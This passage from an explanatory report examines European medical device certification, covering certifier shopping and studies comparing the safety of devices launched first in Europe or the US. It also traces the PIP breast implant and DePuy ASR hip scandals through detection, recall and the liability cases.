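Industry's main defence was speed. John Wilkinson, chief executive of the trade association Eucomed, said that Europe made new technology available faster than anywhere else while ensuring the highest safety standards. Another industry group argued that there was no evidence that speed had compromised patients' safety. Wilkinson's claim about speed was plausible for high-risk devices, which did tend to reach Europe first, but his claim about safety was almost impossible to check because the public could see neither a list of devices on sale nor the number of injuries reported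 for each.

The defence of private certifiers' expertise is stronger. An interviewee in The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* argued that regulators had to recruit from industry because the technology moved too quickly for anyone else to know the necessary detail. Derrick Beech, a former head of device regulation in Australia, told The Medical Republic that notified bodies were generally of high quality, and that the scandals involved a handful of the tens of thousands of device types. Beech also pointed out that surgeons inevitably know which implant they are fitting, so some trials that are standard for drugs are impractical for devices.

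One certifier told the undercover reporters that every organisation has to cover its salaries and running costs, whether or not it seeks a profit. This is true, and the FDA also charges manufacturers fees. But a manufacturer whose high-risk device was rejected by the FDA could not apply to another American regulator. The European problem came from combining fees with a choice of certifier and secrecy about refusals.

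### How common was certifier shopping?

No study appears to have measured certifier shopping directly. Researchers would need to know which manufacturers a notified body had refused, which of them later got a certificate elsewhere, and how those devices performed in patients. Researchers could not get the first two because they were confidential.

Informed people believed that manufacturers did choose lenient certifiers. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, told the US Congress that manufacturers could pick the notified body they expected to run the least stringent checks. According to the hospital pharmacists' association EAHP, John Howlett of BSI, a large British certifier, warned MPs that a company whose device failed one assessment could keep seeking approval in other countries until it succeeded. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Shuren was defending the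 FDA against complaints that it was slower than Europe, and BSI stood to lose clients to less demanding rivals. They also described what the rules allowed, without counting cases.

In November 2012, Miller's committee said it was "shocked" by the practice (UK Parliament, *Tighten safety on medical implants*). The engineering institution IMechE summarised the committee's report as finding that manufacturers were exploiting the differences between certifiers. Miller was more cautious in the Commons four months later, saying the differences were "open to exploitation" and that no one knew how widespread the problem was. The committee wanted a record of every approach a manufacturer made to a notified body, which would have provided much of the missing evidence.

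Figures on each certifier's market share would not prove that manufacturers choose certifiers for their leniency, because a manufacturer might choose one for its location, language, price or specialist knowledge. Similarly, the catheter case shows that a company used an incompetent certifier, but not that the company chose it for that reason.

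## Were devices launched first in Europe more dangerous?

Certifiers' refusals were secret, but researchers could often find out where a device was first approved and whether regulators later issued a warning about it. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) used this information in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* and found that devices approved first in Europe had nearly three times the rate of safety alerts and recalls of devices approved first in the United States.

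### Alerts and recalls for 309 devices

Europe had no public register of approved devices, so Hwang and colleagues searched press releases and other announcements for new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010. They found 309, about four-fifths of them cardiovascular. They then looked for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. According to the news site TechNewsLit (2016), they searched American, British and German records and counted recalls, safety notices and software upgrades that fixed a fault.

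Hwang and colleagues counted 232 of the 309 devices as approved first in the EU. Of these, 129 later won approval in the United States and 103 won approval only in Europe. The other 77 devices won approval first in the United States. Of the devices counted as approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of those approved first in the United States.

After Hwang and colleagues adjusted for time, type of therapy, regulatory pathway and company size, the *hazard ratio* was 2.9. The hazard is the rate at which devices with no alert so far receive their first one, and at any given time after approval it was 2.9 times as high among devices approved first in the EU. This does not mean that 2.9 times as many of them eventually had an alert. If 14% of the other devices had had an alert by a certain date, a hazard ratio of 2.9 would imply about 35% of the EU-first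 devices. The gap before adjustment was smaller than that.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a 40% higher rate, which would still be a real difference, to a rate about six times as high. The interval is wide mainly because only 11 devices in the American group had an alert.

TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that American approval came a median of 36.3 months after European approval for devices that needed a new premarket approval in the United States, and one month after for those on the 510(k) route. Of the devices approved in both places, 21% needed a new premarket approval and 40% used 510(k). A head start of one month can hardly make a device more dangerous. If the lack of American trials explains the extra alerts, most of the excess should come from the devices with long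 lags, but the overall hazard ratio combines all the devices and so cannot show whether it does.

### What could distort the comparison

The 103 devices that never won American approval complicate the result. Some may have failed American trials, and some manufacturers may never have applied. These devices belong in an estimate of the risk to European patients, because surgeons could implant them, but they are less useful for judging whether the order of approval matters for devices approved in both places.

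Europe-only devices probably do not explain the whole gap. If the 129 devices that later won American approval had alerts at the same 14% rate as the American group, about 42% of the Europe-only devices would have needed an alert to bring the total to 62. The statistical model also included a separate indicator for Europe-only devices, which should have kept them from driving the adjusted ratio, though they still affect the raw percentages.

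The sample also contains no devices sold only in the United States, because Hwang and colleagues started from the CE marking. Their study would therefore count a device that failed in Europe and never reached the United States, but miss one that failed in the United States and never reached Europe. *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), a report by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, found that 85 of 387 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2011 had never gone on sale in Europe. If many of those had safety problems, the true gap is smaller than the one Hwang and colleagues measured.

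The riskiest types of device may also have been more likely to launch first in Europe. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with American premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of devices with 510(k) clearance, even though premarket approval is the stricter route. The most likely reason is that these devices are more dangerous to begin with. They are also the ones that reached Europe years before the United States. Adjusting for the regulatory pathway removes part of this problem, but devices on the same pathway can still differ in how hard they are to implant and how ill their patients are.

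The effect of earlier exposure is less certain. The statistical method, Cox regression, accounts for how long each device has been on the market but not for how many patients received it. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand may go unnoticed in a device with 300 users and show up quickly in one with 30,000.

Differences in reporting probably hid some European problems. Until a device was sold outside Europe, the study could detect an alert only if it appeared in British or German records. Cohen and Billingsley quote the MHRA's admission that devices could enter widespread use without any organised monitoring of outcomes. American reporting had gaps too. Kramer and colleagues note that the FDA had received 679 reports about one defibrillator lead without identifying a specific problem. They conclude that recall rates alone cannot show whether a regulatory system works, because a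 malfunction leads to a recall only if someone recognises it, reports it and acts on it.

The study is good evidence that devices approved first in Europe had more safety problems. It is weaker evidence that European rules caused those problems, because manufacturers chose where to apply first and may have sent different kinds of device to each market.

### A recall count paid for by the industry

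Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall (2011), in *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment*, had reached the opposite conclusion five years earlier. They worked for the Boston Consulting Group. AdvaMed, the American device industry's trade association, funded the study. They estimated that Europe had 21 serious recalls a year between 2005 and 2009, almost the same as in the United States, and saw no sign that earlier approval had made Europeans less safe.

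Europe had no central list of recalls, so the consultants built one. They matched 849 safety notices to reports that national authorities had sent to the European Commission or, in Britain, published as alerts. They set aside diagnostic tests and radiology equipment, read the remaining 633 notices and graded 102 as severe. They then removed 17 that were not really recalls, which left 85. Where the FDA had graded the same recall, they replaced their own grade with the FDA's, and the total fell to 63. Because their notices made up about 60% of the European total, they multiplied by 1.66 and estimated 105 severe recalls over five years.

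The close match with the United States depends on the regrading. If the consultants had kept their own grades, the 85 recalls would have scaled up to about 28 a year, a third more than the American figure. Using the FDA's grades was a reasonable way to make the two counts comparable, but the consultants could do this only for recalls that also appeared in the American database.

A count of recalls is also hard to interpret without the number of devices on sale. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could calculate European recall rates, because the number of approved devices was not public. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that Europe approved more devices than the United States, so an equal number of recalls would mean a lower rate per device in Europe. A lower rate could mean that European devices were safer or that European authorities noticed fewer of the dangerous ones. Kramer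 and colleagues also questioned the 1.66 multiplier and doubted that the two systems recalled devices at the same level of risk.

The study does not contradict Hwang and colleagues, because it did not sort devices by where they launched first. It covered infusion pumps and needles as well as heart implants, and most devices reached the two markets at about the same time. Even if implants launched first in Europe had far more problems, the difference could be undetectable in the combined figures.

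BCG's 2012 report examined recent FDA-approved devices with a known European approval date and found only two with a recall or safety issue between European and American approval. Because the sample included only devices that the FDA eventually approved, it would have missed any device that injured Europeans and therefore never reached the United States.

### How much evidence came before launch

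Comparing the evidence behind each approval avoids some of the problems with comparing recalls. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) did this for ten cardiovascular interventions that used 27 CE-marked devices. Because the notified bodies' files were secret, the study used assessments that the Austrian health ministry had commissioned when deciding whether hospitals should offer each procedure. Manufacturers applied to the ministry one to three years after CE marking, so the assessments could include studies that the notified body had never seen. If anything, this makes the European evidence look better than it was at approval.

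Only seven of the 27 devices had American authorisation, which came three to seven years after the European one. For four others, the American application or trial had been suspended over doubts about safety or effectiveness, or the FDA had refused approval. The European evidence was usually small randomised trials or reports on series of patients with no comparison group. The first Austrian assessment of heart valves inserted through a catheter found ten such series, with 8 to 86 patients each. The FDA later approved one of these valves after a randomised trial with 656 patients. American evidence was not always so strong, and the FDA approved one graft for the aorta based on a study of 42 patients.

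A catheter meant to treat high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys received its European CE marking in 2008, after a small safety study. In 2014 the main trial for American approval, with 535 patients, did not show the intended benefit. By then, European patients had been undergoing the invasive procedure for years without good evidence that it worked, a harm that recall figures would miss.

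An early failure or refusal in America did not always mean a device was worthless. The FDA initially refused to approve Watchman, an implant that closes off part of the heart to prevent strokes, but approved it in 2015 after a further trial. It also approved a redesigned version of the kidney-nerve catheter in 2023.

Early evidence was often lacking. *Quality and transparency of evidence for implantable cardiovascular medical devices* (2025) reviewed studies of 71 high-risk devices approved in Europe and found that researchers had published only 9% of the studies before the device's CE marking. The review found no prospective clinical trial for 30% of the devices. Notified bodies may have seen unpublished data that the surgeons choosing the implants had no access to.

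The FDA made the same case in a May 2012 report, described in FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012). The report covered 12 devices or types of device that European patients had received and that turned out to be dangerous or ineffective before they could win American approval. The list in Star Tribune's *Dubious devices?* (2012) includes a lung sealant, a breast implant, a drug-coated stent and a robotic drill for the thigh bone.

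The FDA chose these examples to defend itself. *Internal FDA Report Slams European Regulation of Medical Devices as Ineffective* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that the document began as an internal paper while Congress and the industry were discussing changes to the agency's reviews. William Maisel, a senior official in the FDA's device centre, said the agency expected questions about the data it demanded. The 12 cases show that American requirements stopped some bad devices, but not how often this happened or how many good devices the requirements delayed. The FDA approved one of the 12, the Zephyr valve for emphysema, in 2018.

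BCG replied that 12 devices were less than 2% of approvals in the period. This figure is not a failure rate either, because the FDA had never said its list was complete and several of the 12 entries covered whole product types, including more than 160 skin fillers and at least 12 brands of implant for closing a hole in the heart.

Kramer and colleagues describe a small piece of evidence on the other side. The industry consultant Ralph Jugo examined seven devices that the FDA had rejected between 2002 and 2007. Five had European approval, and he found no safety problems with them in French, German or British reports. Five devices are too few to show much, and incomplete reporting could have hidden problems. The FDA had also rejected some of the seven because they showed no clear benefit, and a search for safety reports would not reveal a lack of benefit.

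### What patients gained from early access

An early launch can help patients who have no good alternative. BCG's examples include a miniature telescope for the eye, the first device to restore some sight to people with end-stage macular degeneration, which Europe approved 18 months before the United States did. Europeans could get an MRI-safe pacemaker 29 months before Americans could. A catheter-delivered valve, for people too ill for open-heart surgery or at high risk from it, received its CE marking in September 2007. Some of those patients would have died before an American trial finished.

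In one example, BCG calculated that about 12,000 American patients received a new aortic graft in the three years after its approval, and that a similar number could have received it during the 44-month delay. BCG did not estimate how much healthier earlier approval would have made Americans. Many of the patients who missed the graft during the delay could have had an older treatment instead, so they lost only the difference in benefit between the two.

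Faster FDA review could not have removed the whole delay. For high-risk devices approved between 2000 and 2011, BCG put the average delay at 43 months and attributed 52% of it to the period before the FDA started its review. Some of that time was spent on trials that the FDA required, and some was due to companies' own decisions.

Patients in Europe could not always get a device as soon as it was approved. Two FDA employees, Saptarshi Basu and John Hassenplug, argued that Europe lost part of its lead because getting health systems to pay for a device was slow, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Doctors were also cautious. Hwang told TCTMD that devices approved in Europe before a clinical trial sold poorly until the results came out. Early launches therefore benefited fewer patients, and exposed fewer to the risks, than the approval dates suggest.

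### What longer trials were worth

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh access against evidence directly, using monthly prices and sales of coronary stents at many American and European hospitals between 2004 and 2013.

European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used. The rest arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe.

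American doctors had fewer stents to choose from but more evidence about them. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313 patients, but for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, with an average of 280. Recruiting the extra patients took about nine months, and such a trial cost $1.6 million a month by an industry estimate.

Grennan and Town then examined whether doctors learned from the additional trials. They compared stents on sale in Europe that were going through American trials with those that were not. The stents in trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were about equally unsure of the quality of both groups. Over time, European use of the stents in trials increased and became steadier, while use of the others did neither. They concluded that European doctors were learning from the American trials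 and practically nothing from ordinary use, since nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient fared.

They also built a model of the market to find the best trial length. Longer trials reduce the risk of choosing a poor stent, but delay good stents and raise costs, so some manufacturers don't launch. In the model, the total benefit to buyers and manufacturers was highest when trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. Moving to that standard would have raised the total benefit in Europe by as much as 3% to 7%. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy.

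In the model, Europe's benefit from stents falls by 6.4% if the United States reduces its testing to the European level, because European doctors lose the results of the American trials. The companies and patients who took part in those trials bore part of the burden of Europe's early access. If the United States had loosened its rules to compete for launches, both markets would have had stents sooner, but without good evidence about them.

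Monitoring after launch could in principle provide the evidence without the delay. Grennan and Town estimated a gain of 15% to 18% if doctors learned as much from monitoring as from a trial and the monitoring cost nothing extra, but they treated this as an extreme case.

These figures measure effectiveness more than danger. Grennan and Town assumed that both systems applied the same safety standard, so their estimates leave out any harm from weaker safety checks in Europe. They inferred the value of a stent from doctors' choices, not from patients' health. They also assumed that doctors would have learned as much from trials of the untested stents as they did from trials of the others. Stents are a favourable case for long trials because many patients need them and good older versions were already available. In the model, the best trial is longer when existing products are better, so a device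 for patients with no other treatment could justify a shorter trial.

### Newer comparisons

More recent data are consistent with Hwang and colleagues' result but not conclusive. Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024), in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, examined 230 devices that received American premarket approval between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 184 had launched abroad first, a median of 5.1 years earlier where the date was known. After American approval, companies recalled 58 of those 184 devices (32%), compared with 9 of the 46 that launched first in the United States (20%). The most serious class of recall affected 9% and 7% respectively.

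Every device in this sample had passed FDA review, so Europe-only products cannot explain the difference. Chance could explain it, because the American group had only nine recalls. American-first launches also rose from two in 2013 to 12 in 2023, so problems had little time to appear in many of those devices. Of the devices launched abroad first, 31% sustained or supported life, compared with 17% of the others. The paper's closing paragraph says earlier studies found higher risk in devices launched first in the United States, but this appears to be an error, since Hwang and colleagues found the reverse.

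Stricter testing before approval may have limited benefits. Of 193 devices the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023, 35% had a serious recall, according to *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026). The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). Few features of the evidence before approval predicted serious recalls, although the most severe recalls were more common where the main trial had no comparison group.

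American-style trials before launch would therefore have caught some of the faults in Europe's early devices and missed others. If faults take about as long to emerge after a European launch, Europeans would have found many of them during the three years or more when a high-risk device was on sale only in Europe. American patients would then have benefited from those discoveries, just as European doctors benefited from American trials.

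### Launch order and the choice of certifier

None of these studies shows that certifier shopping made devices more dangerous. All 309 devices in Hwang and colleagues' sample had a CE marking, including the 77 approved first in the United States, so every manufacturer could choose its notified body. The study did not compare devices by notified body, so it grouped all devices approved first in Europe together, whether the strictest or the most lenient body had certified them.

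Certifier shopping could still have contributed to the gap if companies with weak devices both avoided the FDA and looked for a lenient notified body. But the gap could also have arisen without it, because the Directives required less evidence than the FDA did. Even a single European agency that applied them carefully would have approved many high-risk devices years before the FDA. Stricter supervision of notified bodies could have removed the worst certifiers, but Europe would have remained the easier place to launch until it also required more evidence.

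## How the harms were found and the devices withdrawn

Because European rules required little clinical evidence before launch, many faults emerged only after surgeons had implanted a device in thousands of people. The faults in two notorious implants took about seven years to emerge. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a cheaper silicone than the one it had declared. DePuy, an American company owned by Johnson & Johnson, made its ASR metal hip as designed, but the design was faulty. An alert certifier could have caught PIP by checking the factory, but finding the fault in the ASR required evidence of how patients fared.

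### PIP and its hidden gel

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court. After the Commission moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, PIP also had to submit its design. PIP submitted it on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued the certificate 19 days later.

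The design file named a medical-grade gel from NuSil. French criminal investigators later established that PIP had been using an unauthorised gel since October 2002. This industrial silicone cost a seventh as much, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*.

PIP deleted its purchases of the industrial gel from its computer records but kept the records of its purchases of the approved gel from NuSil. Those showed that it had bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. Auditors from TÜV and its French sister company checked the purchasing department several times between November 2004 and February 2009 and missed the discrepancy. PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel whenever they heard that an audit was coming.

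The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) notes that notified bodies announced every audit in advance, although the Directives allowed surprise visits, and that nobody tested the implants in a laboratory.

The first outward sign was that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. Doctors seem to have reported only some of the ruptures, but the French regulator, then called AFSSAPS, had enough reports to see the pattern. TÜV argued in court that the rupture rate had been about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other brands, and had risen only at the end of 2009. If so, doctors' reports could not have exposed the fraud in its first five years. But a rate calculated from incomplete reports may have been too low.

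AFSSAPS inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. It ordered a recall on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. France formally notified the Commission on 9 April, and the Commission informed all member states on 26 April, four weeks after the French recall. The other countries withdrew the implants over the following weeks and months.

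By then up to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP silicone implants, although not every implant contained the industrial gel. About 40,000 of the women were in Britain, 30,000 in France and 18,500 in Spain. PIP had also exported heavily to Latin America, particularly Brazil and Venezuela.

The PIP case is poor evidence that Europe approved devices too easily, though critics often cite it as proof, because a long clinical trial before the 1997 approval would have tested implants made before the fraud began. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ argued that American rules would have helped, because manufacturers there must tell the FDA about even minor changes five days in advance. But that duty works only if companies are honest, and PIP, which deleted its purchase records, would hardly have reported the change.

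A surprise visit, a laboratory test or a call to NuSil could have exposed PIP. The system supervised manufacturers leniently after approval.

### The ASR hip

DePuy launched the ASR outside the United States in 2003. One version, for hip resurfacing, capped the worn head of the thigh bone, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint. In both, a metal ball moved inside an unusually shallow metal cup and could wear against its edge. The wear released particles of cobalt and chromium, which damaged the surrounding tissue in some patients.

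The FDA rejected the resurfacing version, as the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ point out. But in 2005 it had cleared the ASR XL through the 510(k) route, which let DePuy show that the hip was similar to earlier ones instead of running a clinical trial. Tens of thousands of Americans received the hip.

The premarket approval requirement therefore protected American patients from one version of the ASR, but they were still exposed to the other, which didn't need that approval. European rules also let manufacturers support a new device by citing its similarity to existing ones. The ASR is therefore better evidence against approving implants by comparison than for the claim that America is generally strict and Europe lax.

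Australia's national joint registry reported an unusually high rate of repeat surgery for the resurfacing version in 2007 and for the ASR XL in 2008. DePuy blamed surgeons' technique. It withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009 but gave commercial reasons, which did little to warn surgeons elsewhere.

The British registry then found that surgeons had replaced or removed about 12% of the resurfacing implants and 13% of the ASR XLs within five years. DePuy recalled both versions worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one.

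The Australian registry took about four years from launch to publish a warning. Sales took another three years to stop everywhere, because the registry could not order a withdrawal.

### How a registry detects a bad hip

A joint registry records the patient, surgeon, hospital and implant model for each operation. If the patient later has a *revision*, an operation to replace or remove part of the implant, the registry links it to the first operation.

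Registries calculate the share of implants revised in each year after surgery, counting only those still under observation, and then combine the years. Dividing revisions by the number of implants sold would give a misleadingly low revision rate for a new model, because most of its patients have had it for only a short time. The following figures are for an imaginary hip implant.

| Year after surgery | Hips under observation at the start | Revisions during the year | Share revised | Cumulative revision rate |
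|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 13.3% |

A hip leaves observation when surgeons revise it, the patient dies, or it has not been in place long enough to enter the next year. The chance that a hip lasts five years without revision is 0.985 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.965 × 0.96, or 86.7%, so the cumulative revision rate is 13.3%. Dividing the 71 revisions by 1,000 hips would give 7.1%, little more than half the true risk.

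The Australian registry starts with a simpler screen, counting revisions per 100 years of implant use and looking more closely at models with more than twice the rate of comparable ones. The imaginary hip had 71 revisions in roughly 3,000 years of use, or 2.4 per 100. If surgeons revised 4% of other hips within five years, their rate would be about 0.8 per 100, and the registry would flag the new model.

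A registry needs to follow more hips to detect a smaller difference in revision rates. Suppose it wants a 90% chance of detecting a bad design and accepts a 2.5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound one. It then needs to follow about 120 hips for five years to distinguish a five-year revision rate of 12% from a normal 4%, and about 4,500 to distinguish 5% from 4%.

A registry can detect a bad hip implant sooner if it covers more patients. If 2% of the bad hips need revision in the first year, compared with 1% of ordinary ones, following about 1,500 of them for a year is enough to show the difference. Suppose the manufacturer sells 10,000 a year worldwide. A registry that recorded every sale would have 1,500 within two months and could detect the problem a year later, when about 11,500 people had the implant. A registry that recorded only 5% of sales would need three years to collect 1,500 and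 a fourth to follow them, and by then 40,000 people would have the implant. A small country that hosts a first launch will therefore be slow to detect a bad implant unless it combines its data with other countries'.

*From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025) discusses a review of 46 European registries for joints, heart valves and stents. Hoogervorst and colleagues, who conducted the review, checked what each registry published against 33 measures of quality. The typical joint registry reported 60% of these measures and the typical cardiovascular registry 33%. Differences in what the registries measured, and for how long, made it hard to pool their results or spot dangers quickly.

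A high revision rate also needs further investigation, because the implant may not be the cause. A registry that checked 200 sound models by the standard above would expect to flag about five by chance. The patients might have been unusually active, or the surgeons inexperienced, as DePuy suggested. Researchers can test whether inexperience was the cause by comparing the same surgeons' results with different hips. If those surgeons do well with other models, the implant is the more likely cause.

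### What doctors, inspectors and others could find

A doctor's report can reveal a problem sooner than a registry because one serious failure may be enough to start an inquiry. But many doctors do not report failures. Kramer and colleagues found that most American reports came from manufacturers' representatives, while health professionals had no duty to report and rarely did so. The European Commission concluded that better reporting by doctors and patients would have exposed PIP sooner.

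Regulators must also read the reports. According to Holtzman and Redberg, the FDA documented reviewing far fewer than half of them within 60 days between 2003 and 2007. Even when reviewed promptly, individual reports do not show how many patients have the device, so they work best for detecting sudden, unusual failures. A registry is better for finding a common problem that has become more frequent.

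Registries can also miss harms or record them late. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ note that a joint registry counts a failure only when a surgeon operates again, which can be many years after the pain began. Most kinds of implant had no registry. When an EU scientific committee assessed PIP implants in 2012, it had no epidemiological data on them.

Clinical trials can give an earlier warning if someone passes it on. Researchers stopped one unpublished trial of a metal-on-metal hip early because of problems with the device. The British regulator had not known about the trial and took more than a year to tell surgeons not to use the implant.

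Inspectors can find some faults without waiting for injuries. The Cour de cassation accepted that TÜV should have noticed the missing gel purchases at its audit of November 2004, about two years after the fraud began and more than five years before the recall. An inspector would have been much less likely to find the fault in the ASR, because it lay in the design.

Foreign regulators had doubts about both products. The FDA refused to approve PIP's silicone implants in May 2000, but TÜV, which certified them, said in court pleadings that nobody had told it. The refusal came before the fraud and could not have revealed it, though it might have justified closer supervision. Other countries had the Australian registry's findings on the ASR years before the recall, but nothing obliged them to act. Kramer and colleagues report that a foreign recall did not automatically lead to one in Japan either,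 although a global company would generally find it untenable to keep selling there. DePuy nevertheless kept selling the ASR elsewhere for eight months after withdrawing it from Australia, perhaps because it had presented the withdrawal as a business decision.

Journalists used the fake hip and the fruit net to show that they could test the system before anyone was hurt. With real implants, their reporting usually came late. The BMJ published its investigation of the ASR in May 2011, nine months after the recall. Reporters can connect complaints that national authorities treat separately, but they depend on patients or insiders coming forward and cannot force companies to open their files.

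### Recall, monitoring and removal

A recall returns unsold stock and stops new operations, but someone must still find the people who already have the implant. In Britain, family doctors' records did not show who had an implant, and hospitals did not routinely record the device, according to the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ. If a device proved faulty, the health service had no reliable way to notify the patients or their doctors.

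Doctors must then decide whether to monitor the implant or take it out. ASR patients had scans and blood tests for metal, and many needed revision surgery. Experts disagreed about whether to remove PIP implants that were still intact.

In December 2011, 21 months after the recall, the French government recommended removing the implants as a precaution. British authorities said routine removal was unnecessary but later agreed to remove the implants, according to the French news site Mediapart. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), a British review found in June 2012 that PIP implants ruptured twice as often as other brands. The EU's scientific committee said in February 2012 that there was too little evidence to conclude that PIP implants were more dangerous. In May 2014 it found no convincing reason to remove intact ones, except possibly where a woman was very anxious and had discussed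 the operation with her doctor.

Authorities could agree on the rupture rate and still disagree about removal. Suppose that 10% of women with PIP implants would have a rupture over the next ten years. Removing the implants from 1,000 women would prevent ruptures in 100, but the other 900 would have surgery to remove implants that would not have ruptured in that time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a rupture is, how risky the operation is and how distressing it is for women to keep the implants. The harm from the gel itself was also uncertain.

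### Who paid

A company whose device harms patients may not survive to compensate them. PIP was in liquidation one day after the recall. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in 2013, but the sentence did not compensate anyone.

The company's insurer, Allianz, had capped its cover at €3 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. That would have been €100 for each of the 30,000 women in France. A French appeal court ordered Allianz to compensate 29 women but rejected claims from two others who had their operations in Italy and Canada.

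ASR patients could claim from a large, solvent company. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to roughly 8,000 Americans who had needed the hip removed, an average of about $300,000 before lawyers' fees. Women with PIP implants had to look for another defendant, and TÜV was the obvious one.

### When a certifier is liable

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have found the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the Directives required of a notified body.

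The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply with the rules had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to national law.

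This standard gives a certifier an incentive not to look very hard, since it will then have less evidence to act on. This problem was the central issue in the French litigation.

A commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay provisional compensation in November 2013. TÜV paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women before an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation annulled that decision in October 2018. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, the appeal judges had failed to consider whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch between gel and implants.

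In a second case, about 20,000 women won provisional payments of €3,000 each in 2017. The appeal court in Aix found TÜV liable in February 2021 and admitted 13,456 claimants. According to its press release (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), it rejected another 6,205 because their papers did not show that they had the certified implant. Poor records therefore kept some women from getting compensation as well as a timely warning.

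An appeal court in Paris also found TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The court's summary on justice.fr (2021) lists provisional payments of €3,000 or €6,000, partly for the anxiety the women had suffered. In 2023 the court in Aix awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

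TÜV's best argument was that the check was difficult. PIP used many materials to make many products, so comparing purchases of one gel with production of one implant meant separating the orders and allowing for old stock. TÜV said that an auditor would do this only if already suspicious. This defence would be fair if PIP had bought too little gel for a few months, but it is much weaker given that the company bought none for a year and made 20,000 implants. TÜV's own auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

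In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault, but it sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. Women who received their implants before the audit of November 2004 may therefore find it harder to claim. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026) report in *Product Liability and Safety* that the court confirmed in two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have detected the defect.

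German courts reached the opposite result. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that more than 240 German decisions dismissed claims, the last becoming final that autumn, and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims. The company also points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that French criminal courts treated it as a victim of the fraud. That does not settle the civil claims, because a certifier that was deceived may also have been careless.

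The same certificate exposed TÜV to damages in France but not in Germany. Women from several countries joined the French proceedings, so patients, like manufacturers, could benefit from choosing a jurisdiction.

Liability on the French scale could change a certifier's behaviour. Provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women total about €40 million, some 800 times the highest fee certifiers quoted to the undercover reporters for a certificate. Even a small chance of such a bill would justify paying for surprise visits. But the threat is weaker if payment comes more than a decade later and only in some countries. It would also do little to deter a notified body with two or three staff, which could go bankrupt and leave patients without compensation, as PIP did.

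| Device | Launch | First signal | Withdrawal | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP silicone breast implants | Quality system certified October 1997; unauthorised gel used from October 2002 | Gap in gel purchases, missed at the November 2004 audit; later, reports of ruptures | France, 29 March 2010; notice to all member states, 26 April 2010 | Up to 400,000 women |
| DePuy ASR hip | 2003 outside the United States; ASR XL cleared there in 2005 | Australian registry, 2007 | Australia, December 2009; worldwide, August 2010 | About 93,000 people |

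## What limited certifier shopping and unsafe launches in medicine

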